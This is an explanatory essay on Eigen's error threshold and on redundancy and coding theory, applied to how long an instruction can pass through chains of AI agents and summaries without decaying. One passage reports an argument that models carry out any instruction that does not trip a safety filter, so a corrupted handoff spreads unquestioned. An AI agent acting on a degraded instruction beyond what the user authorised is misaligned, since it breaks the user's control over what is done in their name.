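# Eigen's error threshold and how long an instruction can be and still survive repeated copying

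## What the error threshold says and why it is asked of chains of AI agents

The error threshold is a limit on how much information can persist in things that copy themselves. The idea comes from research on the origin of life, where those things are molecules such as RNA. An RNA molecule is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, U, G and C. It can serve as a template for its own copies, but the copying sometimes goes wrong. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the physical chemist Manfred Eigen showed that for a given accuracy per letter, there is a maximum length beyond which natural selection can no longer keep the correct sequence in the population. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles that maximum, while increasing the correct sequence's advantage over its rivals raises it only a little.

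Long written instructions now pass through chains of AI programs, and each program may rewrite them for the next. This resembles copying with mistakes, which raises the question of whether an instruction can be too long to survive the chain. The analogy needs care because Eigen's limit depends on selection counteracting copying mistakes, and a chain of AI programs may have no selection.

### Copying, and what selection adds

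A copyist reproduces a message of L symbols one symbol at a time. Each symbol is copied correctly with probability q, the fidelity, and incorrectly with probability u = 1 − q, the error rate. If mistakes are independent, the whole copy is correct with probability q^L, which can be very small for a long message even when q is high. Eigen plotted the case of 100 symbols at three fidelities. At 99.9 per cent, a copy contains 0.1 mistakes on average, and about 90 per cent of copies are perfect. At 99 per cent, the average is one mistake, and 37 per cent of copies are perfect. At 90 per cent, the average is ten mistakes, and fewer than 3 copies in 100,000 are perfect.

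Now suppose that the copyist throws the original away and the next copyist works from the copy. At 99 per cent fidelity, the chance that all 100 symbols are still right is 37 per cent after one copy, 13 per cent after two and below 1 per cent after five. Errors accumulate because a later copyist cannot tell a mistake from the original wording, and a second mistake rarely undoes the first. In a single chain like this, every message eventually decays, however short, and longer ones decay sooner.

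In a population, by contrast, thousands of copies exist side by side, each of them a possible template for more, and some versions multiply faster than others. A version's fitness is, roughly, the rate at which it leaves copies. Selection is the resulting shift in the population, as fast versions become common and slow ones become rare without anyone choosing between them. Faulty copies still appear constantly, but the correct version can replace its losses if it multiplies fast enough. Eigen made this precise by taking the rate at which a version produces exact copies and subtracting the rate at which they decay. The version persists if this net rate exceeds the average productivity of its competitors, and Eigen offered that condition as a physical definition of Darwin's "fittest".

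A dice game in the same paper illustrates how much selection can shorten a search. The player has to reach one particular sequence of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by throwing a twenty-sided die for each position in turn. There are about 10^130 possible sequences, so the game would practically never end. Eigen then changes the rules so that the player leaves a position alone once it is right. About five of the 100 positions will be right by luck at the start, and each of the other 95 needs 20 throws on average, so the game takes about 1,900 throws. The die is as random as before, so all the improvement comes from treating right positions differently from wrong ones.

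Ordinary selection is weaker than that rule, and mistakes can overwhelm it. The textbook *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows this with computed populations in which one version multiplies ten times as fast as all the others, for messages of 5, 10, 50 and 100 symbols. The mixture of versions changes as the error rate rises, until it stops changing at some critical rate. From that rate upward, the population carries no information about which version was the fittest. The transition is sharper for longer messages. This critical rate is called the error threshold. The term also refers to the same limit expressed as the greatest message length that a given error rate allows.

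### How AI agents hand on work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. Simon Willison praised the clarity of this definition in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A language model is a program that produces text. Tools let it use that text to act, for example to search the web, edit a file or run a command. Each result becomes input for the model's next step, and the loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is done.

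Agents also give work to other agents, usually to save space in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A search through dozens of files would fill the window with material the agent needs only once, so the agent starts a subagent, which does the search in its own window and reports back. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent agent's conversation. It receives only a written prompt from the parent and returns only its final message.

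The subagent has to guess or rediscover whatever the parent leaves out of that prompt. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a system for long research tasks with the same bottleneck, in which the main agent communicates with its subagents only through a written brief. When the brief held only an instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the main agent had already confirmed.

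Most of these structures are wide and shallow. SearchSwarm allows a single level of delegation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation by default, although a user can change the limit, and the developer toolkit supports workflows with dozens to hundreds of agents. Counting layers probably understates how often a text gets rewritten, because reports also travel back up the tree. And when an agent's own context window fills, Claude Code replaces the long working record with a short summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. An agent on a task of several days may therefore pass its instructions to itself many times without delegating anything.

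Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. A small mistake in a handoff, such as a wrong deadline, therefore reaches a subagent with the user's authority behind it. They use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of human organisations, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that current models comply with any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter, so a slight mismatch of intent can pass quickly from agent A to B to C without any agent in between questioning it. They offer no measurements, but the argument matters here because an agent that does not question its instructions will act on a corrupted copy as readily as on a faithful one.

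### Verbatim, restated or summarised

An example will help, and it can serve throughout. A company is moving its billing software to new servers. The project lead writes a brief of 100 items for the agent in charge:

- 20 named people, such as the owner of each component and the engineer on call
- 25 deadlines and permitted time windows
- 40 settings and dependencies, such as port numbers, software versions and which database has to move first
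- 15 prohibitions, for instance that nobody may roll back the database schema

The brief is a specification, the full set of requirements, limits and facts that the project lead wants obeyed. An item is one requirement or fact that can be checked separately, and it corresponds to a symbol in Eigen's molecules. The brief's contents are modelled on the smaller briefs tested in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026). Each of those contained twelve such facts, and some described software migrations, with owners, a deadline, a deployment window and a ban on schema rollback.

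The simplest way for the brief to travel is verbatim: the software copies the characters, and no model rewrites anything. Claude Code does this when it creates a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. It also does it with CLAUDE.md files, in which users write standing instructions for a project, and which most subagents load directly. The error rate of such copying is practically zero, so 100 items travel as safely as ten, provided that they fit into the window. (Whether the receiving agent then obeys all 100 is a separate matter.)

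Delegation can fail even when every agent copies its instructions perfectly. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing what agents keep in their context, warns that an agent may pass its entire task to a subagent in an identical prompt, and that the subagent may do the same, and so on without end, so that no agent does any work. LCM therefore requires each nested delegation to narrow the task. Useful delegation generally has to add or change some text, though a system can still attach the unchanged original to the narrower task.

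In a full restatement, an agent reads the brief and writes all of it out again for the next agent. Zeng's experiment used full restatement in a relay, a chain in which each agent sees only the previous agent's message. Each step in the chain is a hop, and the relay had six. Of the ways to pass on a specification, full restatement is the closest to copying a molecule, because each agent has to reproduce every item and can get any of them wrong.

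Unless a subagent is a fork, it works from a delegation message in which Claude summarises the task. Items can now go missing because the sending agent judged them irrelevant or did not think of them. The agent that moves the customer table might receive its deadline and port number but not the ban on schema rollback. That omission becomes serious only if the subagent considers a rollback, for example because something breaks at night and a rollback looks like the obvious repair. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such losses build up: one agent summarises the user's task and gives the next a partial description, and that agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The final action passes the security check but is no longer connected to what the user authorised.

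Real systems mix these routes. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of safety risks in delegation, the first agent chooses whether to forward a task unchanged or to split it, rephrase it or leave out sensitive context, and the second agent sees only what the first one sends. An ordinary Claude Code subagent gets the CLAUDE.md files verbatim and the task as a summary. The built-in agents for exploring and planning skip those files at startup, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule these agents need, such as one to ignore a certain directory, when asking Claude to delegate. Whether a prohibition survives delegation can therefore depend on where the project lead wrote it.

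### What takes the place of selection

A workflow with a hundred agents is a population in the sense that it contains a hundred versions of the brief, or of parts of it. But unlike in Eigen's population, a faithful version does not multiply faster than one with the wrong deadline, since agents pass on both equally readily. In Eigen's model, the correct sequence is the one that copies itself best, whereas a brief is correct if it says what the project lead wanted. Eigen made a related remark about the mathematical theory of communication, which always needs "somebody" to define beforehand what counts as information and what as nonsense. The project lead does this for the brief, but the agent at the fifth hop has no access to the project lead and may never have seen the original text.

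*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of how a user's intent is lost along a chain of agents. It assumes that each hop preserves the intent with probability 1 − ε, so the share lost after k hops is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 3 per cent, an assumed figure, five hops lose about 14 per cent of the intent and ten hops lose about 26 per cent. The formula doesn't include the length of the instruction, so it gives the same loss for a brief of ten items as for a brief of a thousand.

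That is reasonable if the worry is the average share of items that get through, but badly misleading if every item has to be right. If each item independently has the same 3 per cent chance of error at each hop, about 86 of the 100 migration items are still correct on average after five hops, which matches the simple model. The chance that all 100 are correct is about one in four million, compared with 22 per cent for all the items in a brief of ten. Which measure to use depends on the brief. A wrong phone number for the engineer on call delays somebody by a few minutes, but losing one prohibition can wreck the migration even if the other 99 items arrive intact.

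The stricter measure is the natural one for a threshold, because Eigen's limit also concerns the whole sequence. Here, a specification of L items survives a fixed number of hops, k, if the last agent has at least a 50% chance of holding all L items correctly. The 50% bar is arbitrary, and a higher one would work as well. If no step favours faithful copies, is there a length L beyond which a specification cannot survive k hops?

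## Before Eigen: how redundancy protects a message, 1948 to 1963

Communication engineers faced a version of this problem more than twenty years before Eigen, on telegraph and telephone lines that garbled some of what they carried. They dealt with it by adding redundancy, which means sending more symbols than the message needs so that the receiver can detect and repair mistakes. With enough redundancy, even a very long message can cross a noisy line almost without error. It can also cross a long chain of noisy lines if relays along the way repair the mistakes.

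### Shannon's coding theorem

The theory begins with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He measured the choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely symbols, 0 and 1. The channel carries the symbols, and noise randomly changes some of them on the way.

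One of his examples is a line that carries 1,000 bits per second and flips one in a hundred, so that a 0 arrives as a 1 or the reverse. It is tempting to credit this line with 990 bits per second. But the receiver doesn't know which ten bits are wrong, and that ignorance has a cost too. On a line of pure noise, half of the symbols would still be right by luck, although the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. Shannon therefore subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the original. For a flip chance p, this uncertainty per bit is

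H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0.081 for p = 0.01. The line really transmits 919 bits per second. That is also its capacity, the highest rate that any way of using it can achieve.

An obvious defence against noise is a repetition code, in which the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority. At a flip chance of 0.01, the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Errors become more than 30 times rarer, but the transmission rate falls to a third. Five copies bring the chance of error down to 0.00001, at a fifth of the original rate. Shannon's coding theorem states that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, so it is "by no means true", as he wrote, that an error rate near zero requires a transmission rate near zero. Above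 capacity no code can do this, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds capacity.

The theorem relies on long blocks. A code spreads the message over a block of symbols so that valid blocks differ from each other in many places, and the receiver picks the valid block that most probably produced what arrived. This works because the share of flipped symbols in a long block is very predictable. Suppose the line flips 1 per cent of symbols on average and a code can repair a block with up to 2 per cent wrong. About 8 per cent of blocks of 100 symbols exceed that limit, but fewer than 0.2 per cent of blocks of 1,000 do, and practically no blocks of 10,000 do. The chance of a flawless copy falls from 37 per cent at 100 symbols to about 4 in 100,000 at 1,000. Length therefore hurts Eigen's molecules, which need flawless copies, but helps a coded message,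 which only needs the number of mistakes to stay near its average.

Shannon proved that such codes exist without constructing them. He assigned messages to blocks at random, showed that the average error over all possible assignments shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, and concluded that at least one assignment must do as well as the average. He did describe one small code, which he credited to a method of Richard Hamming's. It adds three check bits to four message bits, and the sender chooses each check bit so that a particular group of four bits has an even sum. If one of the seven bits flips, some of these sums become odd, and the pattern of odd sums shows which bit flipped. Repeating each message bit three times would take twelve bits instead of seven.

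Ordinary language has redundancy of its own. Shannon estimated that efficient coding of English could save a telegraph about half its time. But the redundancy this coding would remove helps readers work out many wrong letters from context. It would protect some parts of the billing brief from the previous section better than others. A reader can easily repair "schema rolback", but if a port number changes from 5432 to 5433, the wrong number looks as plausible as the right one.

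### A hundred hops, with and without repair

Now suppose one bit crosses 100 lines in a row, each of which flips it with probability p = 0.01. If every relay passes on what it received, the bit is wrong after k hops with probability (1 − (1 − 2p)^k)/2, which accounts for later flips that undo earlier ones. For 100 hops this is 0.43. A pure guess would be wrong half the time, so very little of the message is left. Sending three copies down the whole chain and taking a majority at the far end barely helps, because the majority is still wrong with probability 0.40.

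If each relay instead takes the majority of the three copies it receives and sends out three fresh copies of that value, each hop fails with probability 0.0003, and after 100 hops the bit has only about a 0.03 probability of being wrong. The number of symbols and the noise are unchanged. The improvement comes from voting at every hop, when usually at most one of the three copies has flipped.

Restoring works only while the message still contains the answer. The data processing inequality, which Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, use as a lemma, makes this exact. Let X be the original, Y the message that a relay receives, and Z the message that it sends on. If the relay knows about X only through Y, then

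I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The majority vote obeys this inequality too. It adds nothing to what the three copies reveal about the original bit, and it even discards a little, since the next relay can't tell a vote of 3–0 from one of 2–1.

The inequality holds for any relay, however capable. If the fourth agent in a chain drops the ban on schema rollback, and nothing else in its message implies the ban, the fifth agent cannot recover it from that message. The fifth agent might guess the ban because many migrations have one, but then it would also add the ban to briefs that never contained it, and its guess would be no more informative than Shannon's coin. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) builds a related limit into a model of AI agents that report up a tree, where an extra tier of summaries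 can only lose findings.

A later stage can do better if it has another route to the original signal. In *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) study a receiver with a fixed budget of faulty parts. Suppose the receiver divides these parts equally between two stages, and the second stage receives only the output of the first. All the information must then pass through each half in turn, which halves the upper limit that the parts set on how much can reach the final estimate. If the second stage also receives the raw signal, the limit is not halved.

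### Longer chains need longer codes

Threefold repetition protects a bit well across 100 hops but not across 10,000. The table gives the chance that a single bit is wrong, assuming a flip chance of 0.01 and a perfect majority vote at every hop.

| Copies per hop | After 1 hop | After 100 hops | After 1,000 hops | After 10,000 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
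| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Each extra pair of copies allows roughly 30 times as many hops at the same risk, so the code needs to lengthen only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of hops. A longer message also needs more copies, because more bits can go wrong. With three copies per hop, a message of 100 bits has only about a 5 per cent chance of crossing 100 hops intact. Five copies raise this to 91 per cent and seven to 99.7 per cent. Where relays restore the message, then, its length affects how much redundancy it needs but has no hard limit.

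No code of fixed length is enough for every chain. In *On Capacity of Line Networks*, Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007) considered a chain in which the sender and the final receiver may use codes of any length, but the relays work on blocks of a fixed length. They proved that as the chain grows without limit, it can carry only what a code of that block length can carry with no errors at all. For bit-flipping lines that amount is zero, because random flips can turn any block into any other, however rarely. They also showed that information can keep flowing at a steady rate if the relays' block length grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, and that bit-flipping lines require this growth.

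Most relays can still be very simple. In *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying*, Ling and Scarlett (2021) designed a scheme for sending a single bit in which three quarters of the relays forward each symbol as received. Most of the others take a majority of three, and a few take majorities of majorities over longer blocks. In a chain of 1,024 hops, 768 of the 1,023 relays only forward, and just three handle blocks as long as 81 bits.

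The proof works upwards through the ranks of relays. Suppose a block goes wrong between two neighbouring relays of one rank with probability at most e. Four such stretches lie between neighbouring relays of the next rank, so a block goes wrong there with probability at most 4e. The higher relay takes a majority of three blocks, which fails with probability at most 3 × (4e)² = 48e². If e is at most 1/48, then so is 48e², and the same bound holds at every rank. For noisier lines, Ling and Scarlett first repeat each symbol a fixed number of times. The total transmission time grows only in proportion to the number of hops. For chains of AI agents, this suggests that a few thorough checks might help as much as a light check at every handoff, if the agents have something to check against.

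### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

So far we have assumed that the relays' votes are counted without error. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He asked how a machine or a nervous system could compute reliably if each of its parts sometimes fails, and he treated error as an essential part of the process instead of an accident.

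His construction replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. The machine performs every operation many times in parallel, and random failures leave some wires with the wrong value. After each operation, a "restoring organ" built from parts as unreliable as the rest combines wires from the bundle in random groups and uses majority votes to make a small wrong minority smaller.

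A short calculation for votes among three wires shows when this can work. Suppose that each input is wrong with probability x, independently of the other two, and that the voting part flips its own result with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

When x is just below one half, the right value has only a slight lead. The vote multiplies this lead by 1.5, and the voting part's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The lead therefore grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, or ε < 1/6. In a very large bundle with ε = 0.01, repeated voting holds the share of wrong wires at about 1 per cent. With ε = 0.15 the share settles at 31 per cent, and above 1/6 it drifts to one half and the bit is lost. This threshold, like Eigen's, is an error rate beyond which a correcting process can no longer offset new errors.

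The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal here, and equally for voting among AI agents, because three agents that make the same mistake will all vote for it.

According to Evans and colleagues, von Neumann showed that if the failure rate is small enough, any logical function can be computed by a circuit of faulty parts that gives the right answer with a fixed probability above one half. The circuit's longest path from input to output is at most a constant factor longer than in a perfect circuit. Nicholas Pippenger later proved that some circuits need a longer path, and that the approach is impossible beyond a certain level of noise.

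Von Neumann was not satisfied because he had to assume neurons better than any he could expect in real brains, according to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, a paper from about ten years later. But the need for constant repair has remained. Gács (1986) wrote that information stored anywhere during such a computation decays and must be "actively maintained".

### Many copies and no repair

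Copies can also multiply without anyone repairing them. Suppose a scribe makes b copies of a one-bit message, other scribes make b copies of each of these, and so on for n rounds, and each copying has a chance ε of flipping the bit. Evans and colleagues asked whether a reader who sees all the final copies but none of the earlier ones can infer the original bit. Earlier work had settled this for regular branching in 1995, and they extended the answer to branching of any shape.

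Each final copy contains at most (1 − 2ε)^(2n) bits of information about the original. There are bⁿ final copies, so together they contain at most [b(1 − 2ε)²]ⁿ bits. If b(1 − 2ε)² is less than 1, this total shrinks towards zero and the original is lost. If b(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, the reader can do better than guessing after any number of rounds, and a simple majority vote is enough.

When each scribe makes two copies, the critical flip chance is about 0.146. With a flip chance of ε = 0.1, 20 rounds produce about a million final copies, each with only a 50.6 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote over all the final copies is right at least 72 per cent of the time, for any number of rounds. Certainty is impossible because a single flip in the first round corrupts the starting point for half of all later copies. At ε = 0.2, the million copies together contain at most 0.0014 bits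 of information about the original.

In *Information flow on trees*, Mossel and Peres found the corresponding threshold for other kinds of noise when the reader only counts how many final copies show each symbol. In some cases below that threshold, the full arrangement of symbols still contains information that the counts do not, so knowing which copies share an ancestor can help.

Branching can therefore preserve information without selection, but only for someone who compares many of the final copies. A subagent at the end of one branch sees only one copy, so it gains nothing from the others.

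### Orgel's error catastrophe

The parts in von Neumann's machine fail at a constant rate, but in a living cell the error rate might rise. Cells make proteins with machinery that consists partly of proteins, so mistakes in that machinery can cause mistakes in the proteins it makes, including those that form new machinery. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed that this feedback could amplify errors until the cell died, and that this might explain ageing. Such a runaway process is called an "error catastrophe". Experiments have not supported it as an explanation of ageing.

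This kind of feedback doesn't always make the error rate keep rising. Suppose that even perfect machinery gets 0.1 per cent of its output wrong, and that each percentage point of error in the machinery adds *a* percentage points of error to its output. The error rate settles at 0.2 per cent if *a* is 0.5, but if *a* is 1.5 it passes 11 per cent after ten rounds and continues to rise.

A relayed brief could have the same weakness if it included an instruction for each agent to pass on all prohibitions word for word, because losing that instruction would make every later loss more likely. Biologists later also used "error catastrophe" for the loss of information beyond Eigen's threshold, although copying accuracy stays fixed in Eigen's model.

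## Eigen's derivation of a maximum length, 1971 to 1977

Eigen wanted to know how the first self-copying molecules could gain and keep information when they had only their different rates of copying to rely on. They had no engineer to design a code in advance or place relays to repair a message on its way. The maximum length of an instruction followed from his answer.

### The problem Eigen set himself

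Nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) contain a cell's instructions for making proteins. Proteins do most of the cell's chemical work, including copying the nucleic acids, so biologists often asked which came first. Eigen thought this question was unproductive. He compared the cell to a line that must have begun somewhere, but whose starting point stops mattering once it is closed into a loop. He wanted a theory of how such a loop could form from initially unorganised molecules.

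Eigen's dice game shows that pure chance could not have done it. The physicist Eugene Wigner had argued from quantum mechanics that it would be a miracle for a living thing to produce a copy of itself. Eigen accepted the calculation but rejected its premise that a living thing interacts with its nutrients essentially at random. A template's interactions are not random, because its sequence determines what forms on it.

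Selection among templates still requires three conditions. The system needs a steady supply of energy-rich building blocks, because without one it would run down to chemical equilibrium. Each molecule must also promote its own production, so that twice as many molecules make copies twice as fast. Otherwise every type would settle at some constant level, and useless old variants would persist. Finally, copying must sometimes produce errors, and the faulty copies must also serve as templates, or nothing new could spread.

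These conditions lead to a set of coupled differential equations. In *Bridging from Chemistry to the Life Sciences*, the theoretical chemist Peter Schuster (2018) recalled that Eigen, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, came to his desk in Göttingen looking for someone who could compute their solutions. Schuster, then a postdoctoral researcher, became Eigen's main collaborator on the theory.

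### The quasispecies equation

Suppose that several types of molecule compete, that copying is perfect, and that type i produces copies at rate f_i. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* shows that the ratio of type i to the fastest type, m, is then proportional to e^((f_i − f_m)t), which shrinks towards zero. If the rates are 1 and 10, the ratio falls by a factor of about 8,000 in one unit of time. All types except the fastest disappear, and the population's average copying rate never falls as this happens.

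With copying errors, each type also receives molecules from the others. The quasispecies equation describes how the share of sequence i changes:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j Q_ij f_j x_j − φ x_i, where φ = Σ_j f_j x_j.

Its terms have the following meanings:

- x_i is the share of the population that has sequence i.
- f_j is the rate at which sequence j produces copies, whether right or wrong. A rule that gives every possible sequence its f_j is a fitness landscape.
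- Q_ij is the chance that a copy made from sequence j has sequence i. In an alphabet of two letters, if i and j differ in d places, this chance is u^d (1 − u)^(L − d). For a flawless copy, d is zero and the chance is q^L.
- φ is the average copying rate of the whole population.

The first part of the equation adds up all new molecules with sequence i, including those that arise by mistake from other templates. The second part removes molecules, as in a stirred vessel where fresh building blocks flow in and some of the mixture flows out just fast enough to keep the number of molecules constant. The outflow removes each sequence in proportion to its share of the mixture. A sequence that copies itself more slowly than average therefore makes up less and less of the mixture, even though it is still multiplying. Eigen's own version also includes decay, which cancels out if all sequences decay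 equally fast.

The equation is nonlinear because φ depends on every share. But φ affects all sequences equally, so one can make the problem linear by letting the population grow without any outflow and calculating the shares afterwards. After a long time, one mixture of sequences outgrows all others, whatever the population started from. Eigen and Schuster named this mixture the quasispecies in 1977. (It is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with entries Q_ij f_j.) It normally consists of a master sequence, which copies itself fastest, and a cloud of mutants around it.

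Schuster points out in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes* that if a population starts out with only the master, its average copying rate falls, because errors create slower mutants faster than selection can remove them. The population settles where the two processes balance. The next step is to find how much of the master is left at that point.

### From the equation to a maximum length

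For 100 symbols in a two-letter alphabet, the full system has 2^100 equations, one for each sequence. Eigen's shortcut was to follow the master alone and represent all its competitors by an average. The simplest landscape for this has a single peak: the master copies itself at rate σ and every other sequence at rate 1, so σ is the master's superiority. (Other landscapes need not have a threshold at all.)

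Let x be the master's share and Q = q^L the chance that a copy of it is flawless. The master produces flawless copies of itself at the rate σQx. The outflow removes it at the rate φx, where

φ = σx + (1 − x) = 1 + (σ − 1)x.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

dx/dt = x [σQ − 1 − (σ − 1)x].

This leaves out back mutation, in which a copying mistake turns a mutant back into the master. A mutant with one wrong symbol has to change that symbol back and copy all the others correctly. For L = 100 and u = 0.01, the chance of this is 0.4 per cent with two letters and, in Eigen's table, about 0.1 per cent with four. Mutants also copy themselves more slowly. If σ is 10, one-error mutants add only about a thousandth to the supply of correct two-letter sequences.

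The master's share stops changing when the square bracket is zero, which happens at

x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

This share is positive only if σQ is greater than 1. The product σQ is the number of flawless copies the master makes in the time an ordinary sequence takes to make one copy of any quality. Only the master's copies must be flawless to count, because a faulty copy of the master is one of the other sequences, while a faulty copy of another sequence is almost never the master.

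At the limit, σq^L = 1. Taking logarithms and solving for L gives the maximum length:

L_max = ln σ / (−ln q) ≈ ln σ / u.

The approximation holds for small error rates, where −ln(1 − u) is close to u. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a superiority of 10, the limit is about 230 symbols. The table shows what happens as the length approaches this limit.

| Length L | Flawless copies of the master | Master's share of the population | Average number of wrong symbols per molecule |
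|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 56% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 30% | 1.4 |
| 150 | 22% | 13% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 4% | 7 |
| 220 | 11% | 1% | 20 |
| 250 | 8% | practically 0 | 125 |
| 300 | 5% | practically 0 | 150 |

The last column uses an exact formula from *Survival of the flattest in the quasispecies model* (Berger and Cerf, 2024). For a two-letter alphabet, the average number of wrong symbols is Luφ/(φ − 1 + 2u), where φ is again the population's average copying rate. The rate φ is close to σQ below the limit and practically 1 above it.

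At 200 symbols, the master makes up 4 per cent of the population, but selection still holds the average molecule to about seven mistakes. At 250 symbols, the average molecule has 125 mistakes, as many as expected if each symbol were chosen by tossing a coin.

Selection also works more slowly near the limit. If the master begins as one molecule in a million, it reaches half of its final share after about 5 copying times at L = 100 and about 31 at L = 200, where a copying time is how long an ordinary sequence takes to make one copy.

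Eigen obtained the formula by approximation. Berger and Cerf prove it in the limit where the sequence length L grows and the error rate u shrinks so that the average number of mistakes per copy, Lu, approaches a fixed number a. If a is less than ln σ, the master's share approaches (σe^(−a) − 1)/(σ − 1), which is Eigen's result with e^(−a) in place of q^L. If a is greater than ln σ, the share approaches zero.

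### Accuracy counts for more than advantage

At the threshold, a copy contains ln σ mistakes on average. For σ = 10 this is 2.3, so a population can keep a message indefinitely even when most copies of it contain two or more mistakes. The message survives as long as more than one copy in ten is flawless, because the master makes ten copies for every one a competitor makes.

The following table gives the maximum length for other error rates and superiorities, rounded to whole symbols.

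| Superiority σ | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.001 | u = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 9 | 95 | 953 |
| 2 | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| 10 | 22 | 229 | 2,301 | 23,025 |
| 100 | 44 | 458 | 4,603 | 46,049 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate, read across a row, allows a message about ten times as long, while increases in the master's superiority, read down a column, lengthen it much less. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a master that copies itself twice as fast as its competitors can keep 69 symbols, and one that copies itself a hundred times as fast can keep 458. Doubling the maximum length requires either halving the error rate or squaring the superiority.

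The logarithm appears because each additional symbol multiplies the share of flawless copies by q, so the superiority needed to offset the errors grows exponentially with length. At 1 per cent error, 1,000 symbols would require a master that copies itself more than 23,000 times as fast as the rest. Eigen concluded that a molecule has to recognise single letters more accurately as its information grows. He noted that selective advantage strongly affects the limit only when it is small. In the table's first row, where σ = 1.1, the limit is less than a seventh of what it is at σ = 2, and it approaches zero as σ approaches 1.

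In Eigen's general theory, a sequence can gain an advantage by copying itself faster, decaying more slowly or producing more accurate copies. His survival condition from the first section, which includes decay, sets a minimum share of flawless copies. This minimum is the sum of the competitors' average net production rate and the master's decay rate, divided by the master's copying rate. It replaces 1/σ in the formula for L_max, so a master that decays more slowly can keep a longer message without copying itself faster.

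Eigen argued that evolution is fastest when copying is just accurate enough for the master sequence to survive, because mistakes supply the variants from which improvements come. With perfect copying, selection could only pick the best of the existing sequences, and evolution would then stop. This reasoning applies to a molecule that may change into something better, but not to a message that someone wants to arrive unchanged, since variants are then of no use.

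### Beyond the threshold

Schuster computed the full quasispecies for sequences of 50 symbols in a two-letter alphabet, with a master that copies itself ten times as fast as every other sequence. The formula puts the threshold at an error rate of 0.045. Above that rate, his solution is practically uniform, and each of the 2^50 possible sequences, including the master, makes up about one in 10^15 of the molecules. About 11 per cent of molecules have exactly 25 wrong symbols, because more sequences differ from the master at 25 positions than at any other number of positions.

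This happens although the master still copies itself ten times as fast as anything else. It is so rare that its speed makes no difference. The loss is also quick. In the earlier example with an error rate of 1 per cent, if a population starts with only 300-symbol masters, their share falls to one in a million within about 21 units of time, and most of the molecules that replace them are mutants of mutants.

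With 50 symbols, a very large population could contain every possible sequence. With 300 symbols there are about 10^90 sequences, far more than any population has molecules, so the molecules occupy only a tiny part of the possible sequences at any moment. They may still resemble each other because they descend from recent common ancestors. But copying mistakes keep changing the whole group, and selection doesn't prevent this because all sequences except the lost master are equally good. Long afterwards, an observer couldn't work out what the master had been, even by comparing a great many of the molecules.

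### Why the change is sharp for long sequences

The master's share declines continuously as the sequence gets longer, to 4 per cent at 200 symbols, 1 per cent at 220 and practically nothing at 230. The curve has a sharp corner at the threshold, where the decline ends. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare this to walking down from mountains into a plain, where the slope is gradual until no trace of the mountains is left.

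The corner occurs where two growth rates cross. The master produces more masters at rate σQ, and the other sequences produce more non-masters at rate 1. The larger rate determines the population's long-run composition. As the error rate rises, σQ falls, and once it drops below 1, the other sequences prevail.

Back mutation rounds off this corner, especially for short sequences, where it is common. If the message has only five symbols and σ is 10, there are 32 possible sequences, so the master would have a share of 3 per cent even if all were equally common. The simple formula puts the threshold at an error rate of 0.369. An exact equation for the average copying rate, which Berger and Cerf use in their proof, shows the master's share falling gradually from 6 per cent at this error rate to 4 per cent at 0.41. For 50 symbols, the share is 0.15 per cent at the threshold of 0.045. When the error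 rate rises by the same proportion, to 0.05, the share drops to about 4 in 10^15.

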